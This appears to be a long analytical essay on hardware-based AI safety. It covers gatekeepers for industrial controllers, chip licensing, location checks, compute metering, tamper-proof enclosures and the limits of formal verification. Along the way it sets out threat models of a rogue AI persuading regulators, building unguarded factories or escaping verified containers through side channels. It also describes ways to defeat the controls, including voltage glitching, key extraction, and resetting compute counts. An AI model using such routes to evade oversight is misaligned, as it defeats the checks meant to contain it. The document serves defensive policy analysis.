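An industrial controller is a rugged computer that opens valves, runs pumps or trips circuit breakers, and a distributed control system links many of them across a plant. There seems to be no reliable worldwide count. Infosys, a technology services company, estimates that a typical mine, power station or factory has 20 to 50 control systems, which at older sites come from three or four manufacturers on average. Ten thousand such sites would have between 200,000 and 500,000 systems, each fitted to its own plant.

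Control systems also stay in use for a long time. According to Jung's *Managing the impact of outdated control systems*, companies usually replace their office computers within five years, but many distributed control systems are still running 20 years or more after they were commissioned. Fischer, of the manufacturer Rockwell Automation, writes that plants with systems over 35 years old are not uncommon. Control Design's *Why you should upgrade your control system every 10 years* recommends a much shorter cycle, and Control Engineering's *How to overhaul control systems to keep the line and save money* reports that faults increase and spare parts become scarce after 10 to 15 years. These sources are trade magazines and companies that sell upgrades, so they have some reason to emphasize the oldest equipment. Still, the advice to upgrade every ten years would be unnecessary if most plants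 already did so.

Suppose every new controller has a gatekeeper from some date on, and owners replace a constant share of their equipment each year. If equipment lasts L years, the share of old controllers still in use after t years is 1 − t/L. After five years, 75% would remain if equipment lasts 20 years, and 86% if it lasts 35. Office computers with a five-year lifetime would all have been replaced by then.

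Controllers are older, more varied and harder to take out of service than AI chips. Russell's case for controlling hardware relied on the small number of firms that can make advanced chips, and valves and pumps have no similar bottleneck. If every controller had to be replaced, guarding equipment might well take longer than replacing AI chips.

An old controller can often stay in place if a gatekeeper in front of it inspects incoming commands, so nobody has to change the controller or understand its software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, proposed a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. It would protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use for signals that once travelled on dedicated wires. At a site with 50 control systems, one box at the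 edge could shield them all. A similar box would not turn an AI chip into proof-checking hardware, because the danger lies in the program on the chip and the owner can unplug the box.

ARIA is funding this kind of work. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which has the same title as Ammann's plan, offers £20 million for verified security software. ARIA prefers components that fit into existing systems without a full redesign, and expects to fund three to six teams working in eight-week cycles. The teams build and verify for six weeks, an independent group spends the next week trying to break the result, and the last week is for reviewing the attack and choosing the next target.

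However, a firewall is a weaker barrier than the synthesiser's gatekeeper. It can guarantee that only authorised machines reach the controller, but an attacker who takes over an engineer's laptop is already using one. To stop that attacker, the firewall would also need rules that block dangerous commands, such as opening a valve while the tank behind it is over pressure, and somebody would have to write those rules separately for each plant. The firewall also has to be the only way in, and a forgotten modem or a technician with a memory stick would get round it.

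### Persuasion, fraud and unguarded systems

The plan works only for harms that pass through a guarded device, and many don't. An AI needs only a screen to persuade people to riot or hand over a password. Tegmark and Omohundro would counter manipulation by giving small groups less power to cause a catastrophe. For nuclear weapons, secure hardware would enforce exact conditions for a launch, so corrupting a few officers would not be enough to cause one. This protects the weapon, but the officers and everyone else remain just as open to persuasion on other matters.

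An AI that can't fool the gatekeeper could try to fool the people on the biosafety board. If the board approves a dangerous sequence, the synthesiser will make it, and the proof that it makes only approved sequences will still be true. Srimokla and Petrie suggest requiring signatures from several regulators in case one loses its key or misuses it. This would also force an AI to deceive several boards instead of one, which is harder but not impossible.

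Checking an AI's persuasive messages would require a gatekeeper on its output. ARIA's list of possible projects includes a system that runs all of an AI's output through a fixed series of checks. The proof would show that no output skips a check, but not that the checks recognise manipulation. Someone running an altered open-weight model could also leave the gatekeeper out.

Fraud is a similar problem. A bank can prove that its computers pay out only on the account holder's instructions, but if an AI imitates a daughter's voice and asks her father for money, he gives the instruction himself and the payment meets the specification. ARIA's programme excludes social engineering, as such tricks are known, as well as faulty configuration, supply-chain tampering and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that attacks on the software alone make up 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide. Perfectly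 verified software would therefore leave more than half of that cost, and perhaps more if attackers switched to methods that still worked.

Ammann accepts much of this, and wrote in early 2025 that the approach is not a general cure for AI risk. It suits systems that science understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but is a poor fit for chatbots or anything that depends on what one person will do. Ammann argues for it because many narrow applications can add up, and because secure infrastructure would keep a rogue AI or a criminal from causing havoc while people deal with the other risks. For the systems that remain unguarded, Ammann would start with the operating systems, browsers and cryptographic libraries that many of them share, since one verified component can protect thousands of systems built on it.

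Guarding only dangerous equipment is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it gives up the claim to make the worst outcomes impossible. The plan's supporters can argue that persuasion and fraud, however damaging, don't kill billions of people by themselves, and that an AI would eventually need a laboratory, a weapon or a power grid to do so. That may be true of an AI acting alone, but it is less convincing if the AI can persuade people who already control such things to use them, because a gatekeeper would accept their instructions as authorized.

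### Building new equipment

An attacker can also avoid guarded machines by building an unguarded one. Srimokla and Petrie say their design offers no defence against somebody who builds a synthesiser from scratch, and helps only if regulated machines are the easiest to get. For most criminals these machines would be the easiest, but a capable AI with money and human helpers, or later with robots, might decide to build its own equipment.

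Tegmark and Omohundro want physical security rules to prevent the unauthorised production of chips and robots, which amounts to putting gatekeepers on factories. But someone could still build another factory from unguarded machine tools and parts. Extending the rules to those would mean covering increasingly ordinary equipment, eventually including lathes and electric motors that nobody could sensibly lock.

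When a critic suggested that a hostile AI could set up its own industry underground or in space, Omohundro agreed that the problem was potentially huge. He proposed a network of sensors that provably report nothing except a specified danger, so that rival countries might accept them on their territory and use them to find hidden AI projects, but he said he didn't yet understand well how this would play out. He also said that his designs for a lasting peace require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, so even his version of the plan would eventually restrict computation. He considered the period before that infrastructure is in place the most dangerous.

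## The case for controlling only the most powerful AI chips

Some researchers want to control only the chips and data centres that can train the most capable AI models. Training one of these models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for months, which no phone or office server can match. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He wants governments to cap the total computation behind any AI system at 10^27 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and the speed at which it runs at 10^20 operations per second. When he wrote, nobody had used 10^27 operations to train a model.

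By Aguirre's rough figures, an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip at the time, performs about 10^15 operations per second. A fleet of 100,000 of them could reach 10^27 operations in about 116 days, while 1,000 would need about 32 years. If only models trained with that much computation are dangerous, even a few hundred stray servers are no threat.

### Who makes the chips

The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that etch advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the great majority of the chips, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design them. A control built into those few companies' designs would reach nearly every new AI chip. Aguirre argues that checking compliance with a cap would therefore need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. Most people would hardly notice, because they buy hardware far weaker than that used for advanced AI.

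Distribution is much less concentrated than production. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that smugglers can divert it at each step. This is a reason to build controls into chips at the factory instead of relying on buyers to follow rules, although factory controls would not cover chips already sold.

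### A second processor beside the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which ARIA commissioned, contains the most detailed design for such controls. The design grew out of an idea of Dalrymple's that was close to proof-checking hardware. His chips would have enforced an internationally agreed set of rules by themselves, without bugs and without reporting to anyone. Dalrymple, Ammann and their co-authors concluded that early versions could not do this. A chip can't observe what its user intends, and nobody can yet define many of the safety properties of advanced AI precisely enough for a chip to check them. People would also have to trust the device completely before they had any experience with it.

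Their revised design measures what a chip can observe, such as how many operations it has performed, on which data, and with which other chips. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small computer that sits between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could only sign reports about the chip's work, a more detailed form of attestation, or it could also block work that breaks a rule. Several governments might have to sign any change to the rules, and a chip whose owner skipped an update would stop working after, say, three months.

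A guarantee processor could presumably run a proof checker as well. But the rules Petrie and colleagues propose depend on signatures, counts and test results, none of which proves that a program is safe.

### Licences that run out

Under a licensing scheme, an authority signs a message that permits a particular chip to run until a certain date or for a certain number of operations. The chip checks the signature before it starts work. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or falls back to a short list of uses that are always allowed. Two American research organisations published versions of this scheme in January 2024. The Center for a New American Security called it an operating licence, and RAND called it offline licensing. The tokens that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted for graphics processors work the same way.

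A remote "stop" command would be much weaker than a licence the chip needs to keep running, because the chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. Blocking a licence only makes the chip stop sooner.

Licensing assures the authority that a chip will not run for long after permission ends. It doesn't restrict what the chip does while the licence is valid, so someone with a 90-day licence has up to 90 days to run a dangerous program. An attacker who can tamper with the chip's clock may have longer, unless the licence counts operations instead of days.

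IBM and Intel already use the basic technology to sell data-centre processors with features that customers can unlock later. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that manufacturers might be able to add licensing to existing AI chips by changing their firmware, the built-in code that controls a device. This would be one of the few ways to control existing hardware without replacing it, but it would not stop a well-equipped owner. On some chips, briefly disturbing the supply voltage at the instant the chip checks a signature makes it accept unsigned firmware.

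### Checking where a chip is

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply takes t seconds and c is the speed of light, then

distance from the server ≤ c × t / 2

A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from no more than 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Cables and network equipment slow the signals by uncertain amounts, so the location estimate is rough. Petrie and colleagues expect it to identify the country and usually little more, while CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

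The check locates the secret key, so a thief who extracted the key could leave it in another device at the approved site and take the chip elsewhere. Even an accurate result shows only where a chip is, and a dangerous program can run in an approved data centre too.

Location checks are the closest of these controls to widespread use. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that a version needing only new software was feasible and fairly cheap. CSET later compared timed signals with other ways of locating chips, including satellite positioning, video calls and mail-in inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timed signals and in-person inspections were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

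On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, and already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will begin. Congress is considering a bill that would require some form of location check for exported chips. One of the bill's sponsors said Nvidia staff had privately called such a check feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

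### Limits on linking chips together

Chips that train a large model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data. If each chip can communicate at high speed only with a fixed list of partners, nobody can combine thousands of them into one machine.

Petrie and Aarne would enforce the list with encryption. The owner first declares which chips will work together, and an authority can approve or reject the plan. Each guarantee processor then creates a key, encrypts everything its chip sends, and gives the key only to the approved partners. Any other chip that receives the data can't read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

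Suppose chips can be grouped in clusters of at most 64, with only a slow connection to anything outside the cluster. A company with 6,400 chips then has 100 small clusters instead of one large one. Each cluster can still run any program that fits on 64 chips, including harmful ones. The company can also train a network on each cluster to specialise in a different kind of question, then send each question to the right network. Petrie and colleagues accept that this would partly defeat a limit on size, although they expect the combined system to be less capable than a single large network.

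Under their design, an authority could require a licence for every use of a chip or let small clusters work without one. The argument for this exemption is that criminals will be able to find a few unrestricted chips whatever the rules are, so limits at that scale would burden everyone else for very little benefit.

The components are fairly mature. Modern network cards already encrypt data at high speed, and a data centre could replace its existing cards with ones that also enforce the list. No data centre appears to use network cards to limit cluster size yet.

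### Counting operations

Metering one chip takes only a counter. Metering thousands of chips working on one model is harder, because the total must include every chip's contribution without counting any of it twice. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each chip keeps a log of all the chips whose work could have influenced its data, with the highest count it has recorded for each. It sends this log along with any data, and the receiving chip keeps the larger of the two counts for each entry.

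For example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B with the log "A: 2,000". B performs 1,000 more and returns its result with the log "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". A counts its own entry only once and gets the correct total of 3,000. If the chips passed only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. A log for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

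A developer could cheat by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a supposedly new run as ordinary data, which would reset the operation count to zero. To prevent this, the chips could reject large amounts of outside data unless an auditor has inspected it or its fingerprint has been on public record for three months. A developer limited to 10^26 operations per run would then have to wait more than two years to reach 10^27.

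The same records could also show that something did not happen. For example, if a data centre's signed records account for everything its chips could have done in a month, and none of the recorded work was part of a large training run, then the operator did no large training run there that month.

Metering sets an upper limit on the computation used to make a model, provided that every chip's count is accurate. It doesn't reveal what the model learned, since a model that designs medicines may take as many operations to train as one that designs poisons. The multi-chip scheme has been designed but not built. By 2025 an early prototype could measure a chip's power use in detail, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on signed records of how developers train their models.

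### Sealing the chip

All of these controls fail if the owner can open the hardware and bypass them. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a visible or measurable sign of having been opened. It can be as simple as a numbered seal watched by a camera, both of which inspectors already use for nuclear material. Inspectors will find out later if someone has opened the enclosure, which deters owners who want to keep their cheating secret but doesn't stop an owner who no longer cares about being caught.

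A tamper-responsive enclosure has a fine mesh of wires running through its walls. Cutting or drilling the mesh changes its electrical resistance. A battery-powered circuit then immediately tries to make the chip useless to the attacker, either by erasing the secret keys or by destroying the chip with an electrical surge.

Seals and cameras are available now, but the stronger enclosures are less ready. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of only four devices with the highest rating under the US government's standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM device of the same kind. Petrie and Aarne thought a state could probably defeat even the best. Those devices protect small security processors, whereas an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which its enclosure must release while still blocking tools. They estimate that new chips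 with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced work.

### What a threshold guarantees

Suppose the controls work, and every controlled chip refuses to take part in a training run of more than T operations without a licence. Other chips remain outside the system. Let U be the combined speed of the largest fleet of them that anyone could assemble, and t the longest time that fleet could run before somebody stopped it. It can perform U × t operations. If nobody can move a half-trained model between controlled and uncontrolled chips, then

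no unlicensed training run exceeds T operations, provided that U × t ≤ T

With Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations and a time limit of one year, U can be as high as 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 32,000 H100s. A threshold is attractive because any one group could hold that many uncontrolled chips without breaking the guarantee. When one server was enough to do harm, even 99.9% coverage left an attacker enough hardware. The coverage condition hasn't changed, but only enormous fleets are now dangerous, and they are hard to assemble or hide. Physical attacks also become less worrying, because breaking open one chip gains an attacker almost nothing.

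The guarantee covers only the size of a run. Any program below T is allowed, including one that designs a virus, and runs above T depend on the judgement of whoever grants the licences. The guarantee also depends on finished models not being stolen or published. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a small group with a stolen copy could use a model it could never have built. Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting each powerful model so that only approved chips could run it, with its safeguards in place. That can't help with open-weight models, which are already public. Developers might also merge several permitted models into a stronger one on uncontrolled chips. Petrie and colleagues doubt that merging would improve a model more than ten times the computation would, and suggest setting the cap low enough to allow for that gain.

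Governments already write rules in this form. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the United States has needed an American licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to a company headquartered in China (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). If these are the points that US export rules normally use, the limit is about 760 H100s, and a data centre could rent 700 to such a company without a licence. Officials enforce the limit through paperwork and penalties, and the chips would still work if a customer exceeded it.

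### Why large fleets might be enough

The best argument for stopping at the threshold is that new dangers should appear first in the largest runs. If it takes 10^27 operations to train the first model that can design a new pathogen, that model will be trained in a controlled data centre, where people can study it before anyone else has one like it. By the time smaller groups catch up, defenders will have had time to prepare, and they will have better models and far more chips to run them on. Petrie and colleagues imagine intelligence agencies using AI to find people who stockpile uncontrolled chips and stop them before they do serious harm.

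This argument is most convincing for computer security. A defender with 100,000 chips can search for the same bugs as an attacker with 1,000, probably find them first, and fix them for everybody, but operators of power stations and waterworks are slow to install the fixes. Against a pandemic, the advantage in computing power helps less. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to manufacture a vaccine and get it to billions of people, and more chips would speed up only part of that work.

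Aguirre doesn't rely on the cap alone either. He calls computation a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He expects a cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but thinks it probably won't stop AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption unless the cap is very low. To deal with such AI, he wants strict legal liability and licensing of the riskiest systems.

### A threshold that has to keep falling

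As researchers find more efficient training methods and chips become faster, building a dangerous model takes fewer chips. Aguirre acknowledges both problems. His limits would apply to smaller clusters as hardware gets faster, and perhaps even to single processors. Better algorithms might require lower caps, or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant.

If better methods cut the computation needed to train a dangerous model from 10^27 operations to 10^24, the cap must also fall a thousandfold. A group could then safely hold only 32 uncontrolled H100s for a year, down from 32,000. After another thousandfold cut, a single H100 could train the model in about 12 days. Every H100 would then be dangerous compute, so the threshold could no longer exempt any of them from control.

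A signed update can lower the limit on controlled chips overnight, but it couldn't restrict the chips that the original rule exempted. Manufacturers would have gone on legally selling powerful graphics cards without controls because the cards were too weak to matter at the time. Each cut in the threshold would turn more of these cards into legacy hardware that somebody has to find and replace.

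## The case that even universal replacement leaves conditions

Suppose that governments found and replaced every one of those graphics cards, along with every other machine able to run a dangerous program. Coverage would be complete, but whether the machines really refused every program that could cause the harm would still depend on five conditions:

1. The specification forbids every program that would cause the harm.
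2. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
3. Each chip matches a design that somebody has proved correct.
4. The physical model behind the design covers every effect an attacker could use.
5. Nobody makes new chips that lack the check.

Mathematics can prove that a checker is correct, but not that a factory built it as designed. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but a short circuit or a bad transistor could still have wrecked the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. Those failures were accidents,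 whereas an attacker would target whatever the proof left out, so removing the software bugs might hinder an attacker very little.

### The specification and the checker

It is much easier to specify what a program does to its own computer than what it does to the rest of the world. One person who replied to Dickson imagined a program that sends a database server on the internet a series of ordinary requests, which together trigger a bug nobody has discovered. To forbid this, the specification would have to describe every server the program might contact, including its unknown faults.

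Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the programs and the proofs but not the proof checker, which people have to understand. The 13 bugs in the 5,000-line Linux checker show why that matters. Keel shows that a checker can itself be proven correct.

Even if every computer were replaced, unproven code around a proven part could let an attacker in. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), by the security firm Symbolic Software, describes five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries made by CE Labs, which uses formal verification. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code itself. If CE Labs is right, the flaws were outside the verified code, but they still exposed anyone using the libraries. On a proof-checking chip, the code that loads programs, updates the specification and handles errors would also need proofs.

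### Whether a chip matches its design

Proving a whole processor design correct is beyond current practice. A chip engineer who joined the discussion of Dickson's essay explained that companies formally verify small parts of a processor and test the rest with random inputs. In a project published in 2023, proving that one kind of division always gave the right answer took seven and a half hours of computing. Omohundro replied that the engineers must already have an argument in mind for why the whole chip works, and that AI should soon be able to turn it into a formal proof. The chip would also need to be proven correct only once, since every copy could rely on the same proof.

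Dickson's main objection is that a proof that a machine behaves well doesn't show that a particular physical copy matches the machine described in the proof. An inspector would have to confirm that the copy's transistors and wires match the design, with no defects or hidden additions. That could mean taking the machine apart down to its smallest components, and the inspector would need design documents that would also be useful to an attacker. Somebody using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine, so they can't tell whether the proof they received belongs to the system answering them. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive, continuous physical inspection, which AI companies probably wouldn't accept.

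Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which somebody adds one tiny capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, to a chip during manufacture. Each time the chip runs a certain rarely used instruction, the capacitor gains a little charge, and once the charge is high enough, it opens a back door. The proof about the design is still valid, but the design doesn't include the capacitor. Ordinary tests would probably miss the back door too, because they would have to run that instruction often enough to open it.

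The pair propose protecting the factory, keeping a trustworthy record of each chip's history after it leaves, and designing chips so that sensors are guaranteed to reveal changes above a certain size, though they list this last idea as an open research problem. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed the ways to attack a chip between design and manufacture, and the available defences. They found that no single defence was enough and recommended combining several.

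Sampling is one way to make inspection cheaper. If a factory has altered 1% of its chips, taking apart 300 at random gives a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one altered chip. This would deter a government from sabotaging a large share of production. But if only one chip in a batch of a million is altered, inspectors would have to take apart nearly all of them to be confident of finding it, and few of those chips would work afterwards.

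In early 2025, Ammann replied to Dickson that a signed report from the chip, as in attestation, can tie a proof to a particular machine. This deals with the chatbot problem if the chip matches its design, but a chip with the extra capacitor has the same key and would sign the same report. Ammann acknowledged that people would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. It lets a computer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, and the person checking the proof doesn't have to trust the chip. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, consider such proofs far too expensive for AI at present. They also warn that there are many cheap ways to tamper with a system whose security isn't built into its hardware. A zero-knowledge proof would in any case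 show only that the chip did one calculation correctly, and the owner could have used the same chip for something else an hour earlier.

### Rowhammer and Sinkclose

A side channel is a physical effect, such as timing, heat or electrical interference, through which a device leaks information or can be influenced outside its formal model. Rowhammer is a well-known example. Computer memory stores bits as electric charges, packed closely in rows. On many memory chips, reading the same rows rapidly and repeatedly disturbs the neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. Attackers have used this to steal cryptographic keys. The problem has worsened as memory has become denser, and Omohundro thinks attackers are winning against the people who design defences.

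The array loop shows how this gets past a proof. A program that reads the same few entries millions of times stays inside the array on every read, so the checker accepts it. But on vulnerable memory, those reads may change another program's data. They might even change code that the loader has already approved and placed where no program can write, because they can flip a bit without writing to it.

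If M is the model of the hardware and S is the specification, what the supplier has really proved is

if the hardware behaves as M describes, the program satisfies S

Here M includes the assumption that a memory cell keeps its value until it is overwritten. Rowhammer makes that assumption false, so the proof, though correct, no longer applies to the machine.

In August 2024, a flaw called Sinkclose was made public in hundreds of millions of AMD processors dating back to 2006. An attacker who already controlled the operating system could use it to plant malicious code so deep in the machine that the owner might have to throw the computer away. In a comment under *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, an essay he and Ben Goldhaber published that summer, Omohundro cited Sinkclose as the kind of flaw that won't be acceptable once attackers have powerful AI. Unlike Rowhammer, it came from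 a mistake in the processor's logic, so a complete proof of the digital design might have caught it. But a proof about software would have wrongly assumed that the processor kept its most privileged mode separate.

### Modelling the physics

Omohundro replies that engineers should model the physics too. They already use layered models, in which digital logic depends on the circuit's layout, and the layout depends on how electricity behaves in solid materials. Designers can usually ignore the lower layers, but not with Rowhammer, where certain patterns of reading memory flip bits. He would like new memory chips to come with a proof that they behave as the digital model requires. For vulnerable chips already in use, he suggests identifying every read pattern that flips bits, then having AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce one.

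The second suggestion fits proof-carrying code well. The specification would gain another rule, and a checker would refuse any program that came without a proof that it avoids the dangerous patterns. Somebody would still have to find all the patterns for each type of memory. The rule would also have to cover programs running side by side, since two of them might together read a row too often even if neither does so alone.

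Dickson doubted that anyone has models of physics good enough for this. Omohundro answered that the fundamental laws governing ordinary life are known. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that current theory holds for energies below about 10^11 electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. An attacker with a computer chip is very unlikely to get outside that range. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the debate took place, objected that knowing the laws doesn't help much when nobody can calculate what they imply for a large object. In practice engineers fill the gaps between the layers with measurements and safety margins, and Habryka expected formal verification to fail in those gaps. Even a participant who defended Omohundro's view of the physics said Habryka was probably right about verification.

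Rowhammer supports Habryka here. It needs no new physics, and people who understood electricity perfectly well still built memory that was vulnerable to it.

But a proof doesn't always need a detailed calculation. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. Its energy E is the sum of ½mv², from its motion, and ½kx², from the stretching of the spring, where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. If there is no friction or outside push, E never changes. Since ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² can't be more than E, so

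|x| ≤ √(2E/k)

This limit holds forever, and nobody has to work out where the weight will be at any particular moment.

### Models that overestimate

Ammann develops this idea further. A model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. If it states only that a part will stay below 50 degrees, it can be correct without predicting the temperature. Let R be everything the real device can do and M* everything the model allows. Then

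if R is contained in M*, and everything in M* satisfies S, then everything in R satisfies S

For Rowhammer, a cautious model might allow the neighbouring bits to take any value once a program has read a row more than a certain number of times between memory refreshes. Nobody would need to predict which bits flip. A program that provably stays under the limit is safe, and the chip won't run any others.

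But a cautious model can be too imprecise to be useful. Omohundro gave a simple example in the discussion under his essay with Goldhaber. If x lies between 0 and 1, a method that tracks each range separately, as the Linux verifier did with the 800-byte buffer, puts x − x anywhere between −1 and 1 instead of at 0. Splitting the range into 100 pieces and treating each separately narrows the result to between −0.01 and 0.01. But doing this for ten independent quantities gives 100^10, or 10^20, combinations. Better methods avoid much of this work, but nobody has shown that they can handle the electrical behaviour of a whole processor.

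Overestimating an effect in M* makes the chip reject some safe programs. Omitting an effect, as engineers did with Rowhammer, is the dangerous mistake. Ammann proposes monitoring the device while it runs and switching to a safer mode if its behavior falls outside the model.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, finds little of this convincing. Hatfield-Dodds declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that its approach only moves the problem, because showing that a model matches the real world is no easier than showing that a system is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather the system's makers asked directly what could go wrong, and said in response to Ammann that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

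That last remark is a little unfair, because the monitor checks an assumption that the guarantee depends on. But it does show how much the guarantee assumes. A monitor also measures only what its designers thought to measure, and a capable attacker would look for something they missed.

Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that nobody would produce even a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked. The design has to be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has verified such a design and made at least three copies by the end of 2026. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Omohundro thinks the way to make an unpickable lock is to separate the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing a lockpicker can touch reveals the right shape. Goldhaber later put the chance of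 meeting the first deadline below 10%, because no suitable project had started. The lack of a project is more a sign that few people are working on physical proofs than evidence that such proofs are impossible. But even a successful proof for a lock would cover only a handful of moving parts, while a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors.

### Erasing the keys

An owner can also attack a chip by opening it. Tegmark and Omohundro's defence resembles the tamper-responsive enclosure, but it uses sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation and electric and magnetic fields rather than only a wire mesh. The chip would also send a warning to other devices on the network. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, but they list this as an unsolved problem.

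Erasing keys works well when a machine is useless without them, as with a DNA synthesiser that needs a key to process approvals. But an attacker may want only the arithmetic circuits on a proof-checking chip, which still work after the keys are erased. The chip would have to destroy those circuits, or be built so that they can't run without a key. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest fuses that disable the hardware, but they also point out the risk that an enemy could set off the sensors on purpose and disable thousands of machines. Less sensitive sensors would reduce that risk but would be easier to get past.

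### One layer among several

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods and AI safety, wrote in October 2025 that a proof shows that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. He therefore treats verified software as one of several imperfect layers of defence. He thinks a sufficiently advanced AI could probably escape from a formally verified container through a side channel. He still wants to build such containers because he expects AI to become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, and the containers would be useful in the meantime.

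According to Dougherty, Omohundro told him that he would rather close the gap with the world than fully accept a defence made of imperfect layers. In the debate with Dickson, Omohundro conceded that people would have to combine proven parts in unproven ways for some time. He also wrote that physical failures can't be prevented in general, and that the aim is to put a reliable limit on how likely they are and how much damage they do. This goal is sensible but weaker than making harm impossible.

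The ban on new chips depends even less on proof. Complete coverage can be lost within a day if one factory, perhaps in a state that wants its own chips, makes a batch without the check.

### What the last percent is worth

If every new chip worked perfectly, replacing the last old one would leave an attacker with no machine to use. Now suppose there are N dangerous machines, of which a share u is legacy hardware, and that an attacker could defeat each of the new ones with probability q. On average, the number of machines the attacker could use is

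uN + q(1 − u)N

Suppose 99% of a million machines have been replaced, and the chance q that a new machine is faulty is one in a thousand. An attacker can then use 10,000 legacy machines and about 990 faulty new ones. Replacing the last 1% cuts the total to about 1,000, a reduction of roughly 91%. If q is 5%, replacing them only cuts the total from 59,500 to 50,000, and the money would do more good if spent on better chips. For a 99% chance that an attacker can use none of the million machines, q would have to be about one in 100 million.

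These figures assume that faults occur independently, as they might if a saboteur altered a few chips. Rowhammer and Sinkclose do not fit that assumption, because a design flaw affects every machine that uses the design. Suppose the replacements for all million machines share one design, with a 10% chance of a flaw that an attacker can find and use, and no other faults. Replacing the last legacy machine within the attacker's reach then raises the chance that the harm is impossible from zero to 90%. With independent faults and q at one in 100,000, the same replacement would reduce the number of usable machines from about 11 to about 10, which hardly matters.

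Using several designs would limit how many machines one flaw could expose, but an attacker could choose the weakest design. If ten designs each have an independent 10% chance of a usable flaw, the chance that none of them has one is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Tegmark and Omohundro hope that networks of devices can be more reliable than their parts. They cite John von Neumann, who showed how to build a dependable machine from undependable components. If three components vote and each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Voting works for a decision that several devices make together, such as whether to launch a missile. It doesn't stop a single faulty chip from running a forbidden program, because the chip can run it without the others' votes.

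Anyone can run a program on a legacy computer, while defeating a proof-checking chip takes a laboratory or knowledge of a hidden flaw. The last 1% of machines might therefore account for almost all the danger from ordinary criminals, and replacing them would be well worth the trouble. But Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind an AI that is very good at finding flaws, which would gain less from the old machines because it might be able to use the new ones.

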